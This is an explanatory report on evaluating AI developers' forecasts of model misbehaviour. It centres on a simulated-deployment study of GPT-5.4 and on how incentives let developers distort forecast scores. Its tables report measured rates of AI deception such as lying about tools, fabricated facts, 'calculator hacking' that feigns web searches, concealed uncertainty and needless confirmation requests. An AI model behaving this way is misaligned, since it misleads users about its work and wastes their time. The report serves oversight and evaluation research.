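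| Forecast | Rate per 100,000 | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 127.2 | 0.02276 |
| Previous model's rate | 267.7 | 0.02176 |
| The observed rate, if someone had predicted it exactly | 322.3 | 0.02171 |

The previous rate scores better by an average of 0.000995 per reply, close to the published 0.000996, which the team calculated from unrounded figures. Over 100,000 replies, the difference adds up to 99.5, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10⁴³ to 1 in favour of the previous rate.

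### What the predictions got right and wrong

Most of the predictions were fairly close. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models. The median for GPT-5.4 alone is about the same, and 15 of the 20 predictions for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two.

The other five predictions were all too low. The observed rate was 3.5 times the prediction for Extremism and three times the prediction for Emotional Reliance (encouraging harmful dependency). The largest error by far was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size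 limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The simulation did not predict better than the previous model's rate. It had the lower log loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its mean log loss was slightly higher, and the p-value was 0.66.

| Category | Simulation | Previous model | Observed | Simulation's log loss minus the previous rate's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated Facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +0.000996 |
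| Calculator Hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +0.000570 |
| Conceals Uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 | +0.000138 |
| Confirmation Hacking (asking for needless confirmation) | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | −0.000103 |
| Lying About Tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −0.000974 |
| Other 15 categories together | | | | +0.00002 |
| Total | | | | +0.00065 |

The simulation's best result is for Lying About Tools. The rate more than tripled between the two models, an increase nobody could have predicted from the old rate, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%.

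The team says it cares most about large multiplicative errors, but it chose log loss because it suits statistical testing better than a ratio does. Log loss gives much more weight to common faults than to rare ones. Compared with a perfect forecast, the 2.5-fold error on Fabricated Facts added 0.00105 to the simulation's log loss, while the 21-fold error on calculator hacking added only 0.00073 and the 3.5-fold error on Extremism about 0.00003. An evaluator who worries mainly about rare faults would have to weight the categories differently, and decide on the weights beforehand.

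Against the estimates from adversarial prompts, the simulation did better in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047.

#### The figures that look better

OpenAI's summary puts more emphasis on categories in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer than the previous rate to the real rate in eight of these 11 categories. But selecting categories this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one of them. A forecaster who was always wrong by a factor of 1.4 would have been closer in all 11. The simulation was closer in only three of the nine categories that changed less.

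In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, compared with seven of 13 (54%) for the adversarial prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives these percentages but doesn't mention the failed comparison with the previous model's rate. The 13 cases come from three releases, and the team made the predictions for two of those releases after the outcomes were known. Only four cases concern GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the adversarial prompts got two. The team counted ties as misses, which accounts for three of the adversarial prompts' six misses across the 13 cases.

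Predicting the direction is easier partly because the team compared one simulation with another. If the simulation consistently undercounts harassment, the error largely cancels when the old and new models are compared. This suggests that multiplying the old model's real rate by the predicted ratio of the new rate to the old would give a better forecast. For harassment, that would have given about 54 per 100,000, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. This method is easy to think of after seeing the outcomes, so it would need testing on another model.

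Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the predicted and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 predictions for three models. This is good evidence that the predictions separate common faults from rare ones but, like the area under the ROC curve, it isn't evidence that they are calibrated.

#### Where the errors came from

The team had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its own users' messages to separate errors caused by the simulated environment from errors caused by differences between GPT-5.2's users and GPT-5.4's. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so the remaining gap came from the environment. Most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, had this cause. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

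This is fairly encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and has since corrected that software. Developers can rarely diagnose their event forecasts this way. If an incident happens after a 5% forecast, they can't rerun the year to see which assumption was wrong.

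### Why 700,000 conversations count as twenty

With so many conversations, chance has little effect on the observed rates of the common faults, so the previous rate was certainly the better forecast for Fabricated Facts. But the claim being tested was that simulation predicts misbehaviour better in general, and each category provides only one observation for testing that.

Twenty categories allow 1,048,576 combinations of plus and minus signs, but Fabricated Facts, Lying About Tools and calculator hacking account for 81% of the sum of the absolute differences. These three categories have eight possible combinations of signs. In four of them, the total is below the observed total whatever signs the other 17 categories have, and in two it is always above. The three categories alone therefore limit the p-value to between 50% and 75%.

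Removing Fabricated Facts changes the total difference from +0.00065 to −0.00035, so the simulation does better, with a p-value of about 0.40. Removing Lying About Tools instead raises the p-value to about 0.90. None of these results would support the claim, but someone free to choose the categories afterwards could determine which method appears to win.

#### The nine-category comparison

Nine categories allow only 512 combinations of signs, so the p-value can't be below 1/512, or 0.2%. Twenty-four combinations, including the simulation's own, matched or beat its result, so the p-value is 24/512, or 4.7%. With 26, it would have been above 5%.

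The result also depends on each of three categories: Sexual Content, Non-Violent Wrongdoing (help with illegal acts that don't involve direct violence) and Extremism. Their differences are so large that all three categories favour the simulation in each of the 24 combinations. Removing any one category therefore leaves 24 combinations but halves the total to 256, which doubles the p-value to 9.4%.

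The adversarial estimates for two of those three categories were weak. None of the three earlier models had failed any extremism prompts, so the line was fitted to data with no real variation in failures. It predicted 0.1 cases of extremism per 100,000, and the grader found 4.6. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts for non-violent wrongdoing either. From that result, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4.

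Repeating GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have beaten the adversarial estimates by almost as much as the simulation did. On the same nine categories, the total margin is 0.00052 for the previous rate and 0.00055 for the simulation, and the same sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.053 for the previous rate's margin. The study's one significant result is therefore better evidence that the adversarial prompts predict real rates badly than that the simulation predicts them well.

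The categories aren't fully independent either. A fault in the simulated environment can affect several of them at once, and some overlap in meaning, which is why OpenAI later merged "hate" and "harassment" in its adversarial tests. Both counts, 20 and nine, therefore overstate the effective number of forecasts.

A regulator could set a harder test by comparing the developer's forecasts with those from its own simulation. Williams and colleagues tried such a simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. They drew 100,000 conversations for each of three models, and the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. Predictions from the public data picked the better of two models 64% of the time. The regulator would still need access to the model before its release.

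### How the p-values changed

Williams and colleagues first registered their predictions on 6 March on the Open Science Framework, a public site that keeps dated copies of research plans. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, without changing the claims, the scoring rule or the tests. They say none of them looked at the outcomes until the next day. After looking, they found and corrected two errors. They published the results at every stage.

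| Predictions | Wins against the previous rate | p-value | Wins against adversarial estimates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.135 |
| Registered 20 April, after changes to the simulation | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors, with the outcomes known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

One error was in the software that produced the adversarial estimates. Correcting it made those estimates a stronger comparator and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. Both p-values are below 0.05, but the first came from a faulty comparison and the second from a correction the team made after seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues say the final result should not be called confirmatory.

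The other error was a typo in GPT-5.2's rate for Fabricated Facts, which the team registered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the previous rate look like a much worse forecast than it was. Recomputing the category with 74 changes its difference from +0.000996 to about −0.00122. Averaged over 20 categories, this shift accounts for the whole change in the main comparison between the last two rows of the table, so the typo alone made the simulation appear to be ahead.

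Only the 6 March predictions were registered before anyone could have seen the outcomes, and neither of their p-values is below 5%. (The team says it registered them before the release, but the measurement period was due to start seven days after release and started on 12 March, which implies a release on 5 March. The one-day discrepancy makes no practical difference here.) The April predictions were registered more than three weeks after the measurement period ended. A registry entry proves only when a forecast was lodged, so we have to take the team's word that nobody had looked at the outcomes by then.

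The changes to the simulation didn't improve every prediction. The system card's estimate for harassment was 46.6 per 100,000, and the prediction used in the final analysis was 36.5, further from the observed 63.4.

An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by having a second person check the comparator's numbers against their source before anyone sees the outcomes. The evaluator should also name one set of predictions as the main set and report any later ones separately. The published history is a strength of the study, because readers could not have known from the final p-value of 0.047 alone how unstable it was.

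#### Predictions for later models

OpenAI made similar estimates for GPT-5.5, but nobody could score them fairly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed its simulation so much that the real rates were no longer comparable with the estimates. It said it would make validation a priority for future system cards. A developer can avoid such a mismatch by keeping a working copy of the old measuring procedure until it has scored the forecasts.

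The same document's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol include a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall in bad responses about mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was a factor of 1.2. That suggests the simulation was more realistic, but it isn't a test of forecasting, because the conversations came from the same release as the outcomes.

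Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites, and letting an unreleased agent use live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate those systems' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Given the original session, the code and records of past responses, it produced simulations so realistic that a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Forecasting an agent's behaviour requires realistic sessions, but rare break-ins would still be hard to find in a sample of that size.

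### The claim that nothing new would appear

Finally, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. This is the study's closest equivalent to a forecast of a discrete safety event, because such a behaviour would either appear above the threshold during the two weeks or not. An audit of the real conversations found none.

The threshold depends on what an audit could be expected to find. The team assumed that it would catch every new kind of misbehaviour with at least ten cases in the sample. A kind that was common enough to matter might still appear fewer than ten times by luck. The team accepted a 5% chance of missing anything in this way and assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, which allows a 0.5% chance for each. It then looked for the lowest rate at which the chance of fewer than ten cases was no more than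 0.5%:

P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 replies) ≤ 0.05/10.

The answer is 2.86 per 100,000, or 0.00286%. At that rate the sample would contain 20 cases on average.

The assumption of at most ten new kinds has little effect. Allowing for 100 would raise the required average from 20 cases to about 24. The assumption of perfect detection matters much more. If the audit detected only half of the individual cases and needed to detect ten, the threshold would double to 0.0057%. If it had a 30% chance of missing a new kind regardless of the number of cases, no threshold would bring the chance of a miss down to 5%.

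The evidence that the audit works comes from one example. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the team later simulated that release. But the behaviour was very common in GPT-5.1, so this is only weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer faults. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, a simulation of 200,000 conversations would have contained only three or four cases, fewer than the ten the audit needs, even though the real rate was 12 times the threshold.

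The team didn't say how likely it thought the claim was to be true. The 5% in the calculation is an upper limit on the chance that the audit would miss a new behaviour, not a forecast of the chance that one would appear. A team that was 95% sure nothing new would appear could have registered the same claim as one that was 60% sure. If they had stated those probabilities, the first team would have scored a log loss of 0.05 and the second 0.51. If something new had appeared, they would have scored 3.00 and 0.92. Without a probability, an evaluator can say only that the audit didn't contradict the claim.

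Even if OpenAI had stated a probability, it would have provided only one forecast to score. Of the two previous releases in the study, GPT-5.1 showed a new kind of misbehaviour and GPT-5.2 did not. Adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to that record gives a simple comparator forecast of 50%. A developer who had given 95% to the actual outcome would have beaten it by a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 to 1. If a developer makes one such forecast per release and puts the risk of new misbehaviour at 20% when it is really 40%, an evaluator would need about 35 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. That is seven years at five releases a year.

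## How incentives and control over the outcome distort the score

The tests described so far assume that a developer states the probabilities it believes and does not influence the outcomes. But a proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares only about the expected score, and a developer cares about release dates, investors and rivals too. It also has more control than anyone else over whether an incident happens and whether outsiders hear about it.

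### When a low forecast is worth more than a good score

Suppose a regulator delays any release with a forecast incident risk of 5% or more. A developer believes the risk is 8%, and a delay would cost it $10 million. If it reports 4.9%, it avoids the delay, and its expected log loss rises by only 0.0087. A financial penalty would have to exceed $1.1 billion per unit of log loss to make the honest forecast less expensive for the developer.

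*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes the same conflict in a small town. The mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

Boutilier proposes a payment that cancels the expert's private interest in the decision. In the example above, the regulator could charge $10 million for an immediate release. The developer would then gain nothing by avoiding the delay, and under a proper score it would again do best by reporting the probability it believes.

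The regulator has to know how much the release is worth to the developer. Suppose it sets the charge $1 million too low, and each unit of log loss costs the developer $100 million. A developer who believes the risk is anywhere between 5% and about 8.4% would gain by reporting just under 5%. If each unit cost $1 billion, the range would shrink to between 5% and 6%. Boutilier proves general limits of this kind, and shows that the penalty needs to be steep only near the thresholds where the decision changes.

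A regulator probably lacks the power to set such charges, so a more practical remedy is to base the release decision on an outside panel's forecast and score the developer's forecast separately. This removes the reward for understating the risk, but the regulator then ignores the forecaster who knows the model best.

The score can also arrive too late to matter to the forecaster. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a forecaster who was predicting whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. He expected to earn a lot of points if the answer was "yes", but a "no" would probably take five years to resolve, and by then he wouldn't care. That gave him a reason to overstate the probability. A developer has a reason to understate the probability of a safety event, because it benefits immediately from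 an early release, and the managers who approved the forecast may have left by the time it resolves.

### Preventing, postponing and hiding incidents

A developer that forecasts a 5% risk of an incident receives a log loss of 3.00 if an incident is recorded and 0.05 if none is. The developer can get the lower (better) score by fixing the fault, postponing the release or concealing the incident.

When a developer responds to a forecast by reducing the risk, as everyone wants it to, an accurate forecast can look exaggerated. Suppose a safety team warns of a 20% risk, and managers respond by adding a safeguard that cuts the risk to 2%. If this happens 100 times, about two incidents will follow, although the forecasts implied 20. In a calibration test, the team would appear to have exaggerated the risk tenfold. A developer whose team really did exaggerate, and whose managers added no safeguard,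 could have the same record.

| Developer | Forecast | Risk before any action | Incidents in 100 cases | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns, then fixes the fault | 20% | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Exaggerates and does nothing | 20% | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Warns, then hides most incidents | 20% | 20% | 20 | 2 |

All three developers get the same score. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as dated records of new safeguards and access to each developer's incident logs.

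A developer can postpone a release for good or bad reasons, and either way the delay can distort the score if the forecast covers a calendar year. Moving a release from January to October, for example, removes nine months of risk. A forecast that covers the first twelve months after release avoids this distortion, because a delay doesn't shorten the period of risk.

Hiding an incident is harder to deter. If a hidden incident has a one in five chance of coming to light, the penalty for hiding it has to be more than five times what the developer saves by doing so. For the 5% forecast, that means more than 14.7 units of log loss. The penalty should probably be legal, because an undisclosed incident does much more harm than making a score misleading.

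A developer who gives an event more than a 50% chance gets a better score if it happens than if it doesn't. For example, a developer who gave a 60% chance that a model would reach a danger threshold has a log loss (lower is better) of 0.51 if it does and 0.92 if it doesn't. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a betting market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. They describe the proper scores that avoid such incentives, but find that these can cost far more to run with many forecasters, with the extra cost growing in proportion to the number of forecasters in the worst case.

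An evaluator could remove this incentive by adding a one-point penalty to the Brier score whenever the event happens. The event could then never improve a developer's result. An honest forecast would still give the best expected score, because the penalty doesn't depend on the forecast. But the penalty would also increase the reward for hiding an incident.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

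Sometimes no forecast can be right, because the forecast itself changes the risk. Suppose managers add the safeguard only if the safety team forecasts a risk of 10% or more. The risk is 2% with the safeguard and 20% without it, so any forecast of 10% or more is too high and any lower forecast is too low. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which then keeps cases down.

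The team can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, 20% without the safeguard and 2% with it. The evaluator then scores the one that applies. Boeken and colleagues show that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and no hidden cause affects both the decision and the outcome.

The second requirement often fails for AI releases. Suppose a developer plans ten releases, of which eight carry a 5% risk of causing an incident and two carry a 30% risk. It can't yet tell them apart, so it correctly gives each a 10% chance of causing an incident if released. Later tests identify the two riskier models, and the developer cancels them. The forecasts for the remaining eight imply 0.8 incidents, but the true expected number is 0.4. The developer therefore appears to have overstated the risk, only because its tests removed the most dangerous releases. Collecting a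 new forecast at release, after the tests, fixes this problem.

#### Steering the decision

The evaluator can never check the forecast for the option that nobody chose, so a developer can misstate it without penalty. Suppose a regulator must choose between two safeguards, and the developer believes that the chance of a near miss this quarter is 40% with safeguard A and 95% with safeguard B. If the developer reports both forecasts honestly, the regulator chooses A, and the developer's expected log loss is 0.67. If it instead reports 99% for A, the regulator chooses B, the worse safeguard, and the developer's expected log loss improves to 0.20 because the outcome is easier to predict.

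Chen, Kash and Ruberry find that a score can guarantee strict honesty here only if the decision-maker chooses at random, with some chance of taking each option. The regulator might take the better-looking safeguard 90% of the time and the other 10%. It would then divide each score by the probability of choosing the option it took, so that rarely chosen options count for more. Lying about A would now raise the developer's expected total from 0.87 to 2.97. But the regulator would have to choose the safeguard that looks worse one time in ten, which would be hard to defend if lives were at stake.

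Other proposals don't require random decisions. Chen and colleagues suggest asking the expert to recommend an option instead of giving probabilities. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring a recommendation by how well it would have turned out, whether or not the decision-maker followed it. This is possible only if the evaluator can observe an outcome that doesn't depend on the decision. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that having several forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss, removes the incentive to steer the decision. Comparing a developer with a panel on the same questions may have some of this effect, since a more predictable outcome would improve both their scores, but it would not stop a developer from steering the decision for commercial reasons.

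#### Shading a forecast that affects the risk

A published forecast can also affect the risk directly. For example, a high forecast might tell attackers that a model is an easy target. Alan Chan, who later proposed prediction evaluations, studied this effect. In his simplest model, the event has probability *p* before the forecast, and a forecast of *x* moves it to

*αx* + (1 − *α*)*p*,

where *α* measures the forecast's influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that, if *α* is below one half, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is

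*p* − *α*(1 − 2*p*)/(2 − 4*α*),

or zero if this is negative. If *p* is 10% and *α* is 0.1, the developer does best by forecasting 5%. That reduces the true risk only to 9.5%, so the forecast understates it by almost half. The lower forecast slightly reduces the chance of an incident, and for this developer the gain from that outweighs the loss from inaccuracy.

If very low forecasts make staff careless and so increase the risk, the developer may score better by overstating the risk.

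Chan suggests paying forecasters a flat fee and penalizing them if an audit shows that their forecast differed from what they believed. If honest forecasts are certain to pass the audit, forecasters do best by being honest. An auditor could compare a developer's registered forecasts with its internal estimates. But a dishonest forecast may look as plausible as an honest one, especially if the developer never wrote down its real estimate.

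*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that any strictly proper score can reward dishonesty when forecasts affect outcomes. Errors of more than 5–10% were common in the paper's simulations. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, an evaluator can design a score under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as desired. The paper shows that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes, which is a reason to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each incident.

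Even an honest forecast can do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money. In their example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would turn out to be right if the newspaper published it. All three would pass a calibration test, although the bank's customers would much prefer the first.

### Prizes for first place

Suppose a prize goes to whoever makes the better forecast on a single question. A developer believes the risk of an incident is 20% and expects its only rival to say 10%. If it honestly says 20%, it wins only if the incident happens, so it has a 20% chance of winning. Saying 9% instead raises that chance to 80%, because it then wins whenever the incident doesn't happen.

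*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example and reports that real contestants use such strategies. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on college basketball results, modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then chose the entry most likely to finish in the top five and win a prize.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five questions about quantities and a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two forecasts. The incentive to distort forecasts weakens as the number of questions grows, but safety contests may never have many questions.

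Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They therefore use a lottery. With two contestants, each starts with a 50% chance of winning. The lottery raises the chance of the one with the better mean Brier score by half the difference between the two scores and lowers the other's by the same amount. A forecaster who wants the best chance of winning therefore needs the best expected score, which requires honest forecasts.

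In the twelve-forecast record, the developer's mean Brier score was 0.042 better than the score of the comparator who always said 15%, so the lottery would give the developer only a 52% chance of the prize. A second version runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, it almost always picks the best forecaster, but a dozen safety events are far too few. Neither version works with log loss that has no upper limit, though an evaluator who restricts the permitted forecasts could rescale the loss to fit.

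A public league table is a contest even without a prize, because the developer at the top can advertise the result. Publishing each developer's result with its uncertainty, but without ranks, is safer. Contests also discourage forecasters from sharing information. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on Metaculus who had written fewer comments over time because sharing helped competitors. An AI developer could similarly keep quiet about a vulnerability that its rivals also have.

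#### A platform score that was not proper

Sempere and Lawsen also found that Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other platforms built on the same software used an improper version of the Brier score. Forecasters could update their forecasts while a question was open. The platforms averaged each forecaster's daily scores and multiplied the average by the share of days on which the forecaster had a forecast in place. If the event happened early, the platforms counted only the days up to that point, so each early forecast carried much more weight than if the question had stayed open.

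Suppose there is a 10% chance that an incident happens at the end of the second week. Otherwise it never happens, and the question stays open for a year. A forecaster says *x* for two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0%. The expected score is

0.1(1 − *x*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*x*².

This is lowest when *x* is 74%, although the forecaster believes the chance is 10%. For an event that has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the best forecast is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but they appear to have entered the 1% as 1.)

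The fix is to divide by the question's planned length, even if the question ends early. Both terms then have the same weight, 2/52, and the best forecast is 10%. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and used a proper score on its private platform for superforecasters. An evaluator who lets developers update their forecasts could easily make the same mistake, because an incident can settle a safety question long before the year ends.

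### Adding easy questions

Suppose the developer in the twelve-forecast record adds 88 forecasts of 0.1% for practically impossible events, and none of them happens. Its mean log loss falls from 0.513 to 0.062 and its mean Brier score falls from 0.156 to 0.019, although the developer has shown no new skill.

Comparing the developer with a constant forecast makes padding a bigger problem. The 88 easy questions multiply the likelihood ratio in the developer's favour by about 1.5 million if the comparator forecasts 15% every time, but they don't change it if the comparator is a panel that also forecasts 0.1%. Comparing the developer with forecasters who can recognise easy questions is therefore a good defence against padding.

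A developer can also improve its mean Brier score by avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with a mean score of *p*(1 − *p*) should expect a worse mean after answering any question whose chance lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if the forecaster knows the chance exactly. For the twelve-forecast record, that range is 19% to 81%, and many of the mild events that would reveal a developer's errors soonest fall within it.

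Scoring by total points creates a different problem because it can reward forecasters for copying others. One forecaster, who was among the top 50 on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community's median forecast on every question. An evaluator can prevent both problems by requiring every forecaster to answer the same fixed list of questions without seeing the others' forecasts.

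### Should underestimates cost more?

In his proposal for prediction evaluations, Chan suggests that a regulator could penalise underestimates of a model's capabilities more heavily than overestimates. Underestimating a danger can lead to the release of a harmful model, while overestimating it usually leads to delay or unnecessary safeguards. But he warns that the heavier penalty could give developers a strong incentive to exaggerate.

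The size of that incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the penalty by five whenever the event happens. If a developer believes the risk is *q*, its best forecast under either log loss or the Brier score is

5*q*/(5*q* + 1 − *q*).

A developer who believes the risk is 5% does best by reporting 21%, and one who believes it is 1% does best by reporting 4.8%. An evaluator could reverse the formula to recover these beliefs, but only if every developer had exaggerated by exactly the optimal amount. If some developers were honest and others were not, the evaluator could not tell whether a forecast of 21% was exaggerated.

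Chan offers two possible solutions. The regulator could assess the developer's reasoning as well as its forecasts, and mark down estimates based on vague or faulty arguments. This may expose a developer that picked a high number just to be safe, but assessors may disagree about which arguments are good. The regulator could also penalise consistent overestimates. If a developer always forecasts 21% when the risk is 5%, an evaluator would need about 28 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the overestimation. Even then, a developer that prevented most of the incidents it had warned about would also appear to have overestimated the risk.

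A better approach is to keep the score proper and make the decision rule asymmetric. If a missed incident is 19 times as bad as a needless delay, the regulator should delay any release with a risk above 1/20, or 5%. The developer can then report the risk it actually believes in, and the regulator can change the threshold later without reinterpreting old forecasts.

The case for penalizing underestimates more heavily is strongest when a developer has a commercial reason to understate risk, because a low threshold for delaying a release increases that temptation. A heavier penalty might counteract it, but the right size depends on how much the release is worth to the developer, which Boutilier's regulator also needs to know. The developer will still understate the risk if the penalty is too small and will exaggerate it if the penalty is too large.

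### Running the evaluation independently

Most of these problems are easier to control if the developer doesn't run its own evaluation. An outside body could set a fixed list of questions, appoint people to resolve them and publish every forecast.

| Measure | Understating risk to obtain a release | Hiding incidents | Padding or skipping questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside body sets a fixed list | Little effect | Little effect | Prevents it |
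| Independent resolution | Little effect | Helps, with access to internal records | Little effect |
| Publication of every forecast | Makes a pattern easier to see | Little effect | Makes it visible |
| Audit of internal estimates | Helps, if written estimates exist | May uncover some cases | Little effect |

Developers know their models better than the outside body does, so the body may overlook important questions. Developers should be able to propose questions, but the body should make the final choice. If a new danger appears during the year, the body can add a dated question for every developer to answer.

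Independent resolvers can stop a developer from classifying an awkward incident as a non-event, but they will still record a "no" for an incident that nobody discovers or that the developer conceals. They therefore need a right to inspect incident logs and to interview staff without managers present.

Publication stops a developer from reporting only its successes, as long as the body also publishes withdrawn and revised forecasts, as OpenAI did with its amended predictions. But publishing a forecast immediately can alarm investors or attract attackers, which gives the developer a reason to distort it. The body could instead publish the questions at the start and keep the forecasts sealed until the resolution date. Outsiders couldn't react to the forecasts before then, although the developer's staff still could.

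A regulator can't use a sealed forecast as a warning either. For minor risks, the regulator could open one forecast in ten, chosen at random after the developer has submitted them all. In the earlier example, the expected gain from saying 4.9% instead of 8% would fall from $10 million to $1 million. For serious risks, the regulator should see every forecast immediately, even though acting on them will make the record a weaker test of calibration.
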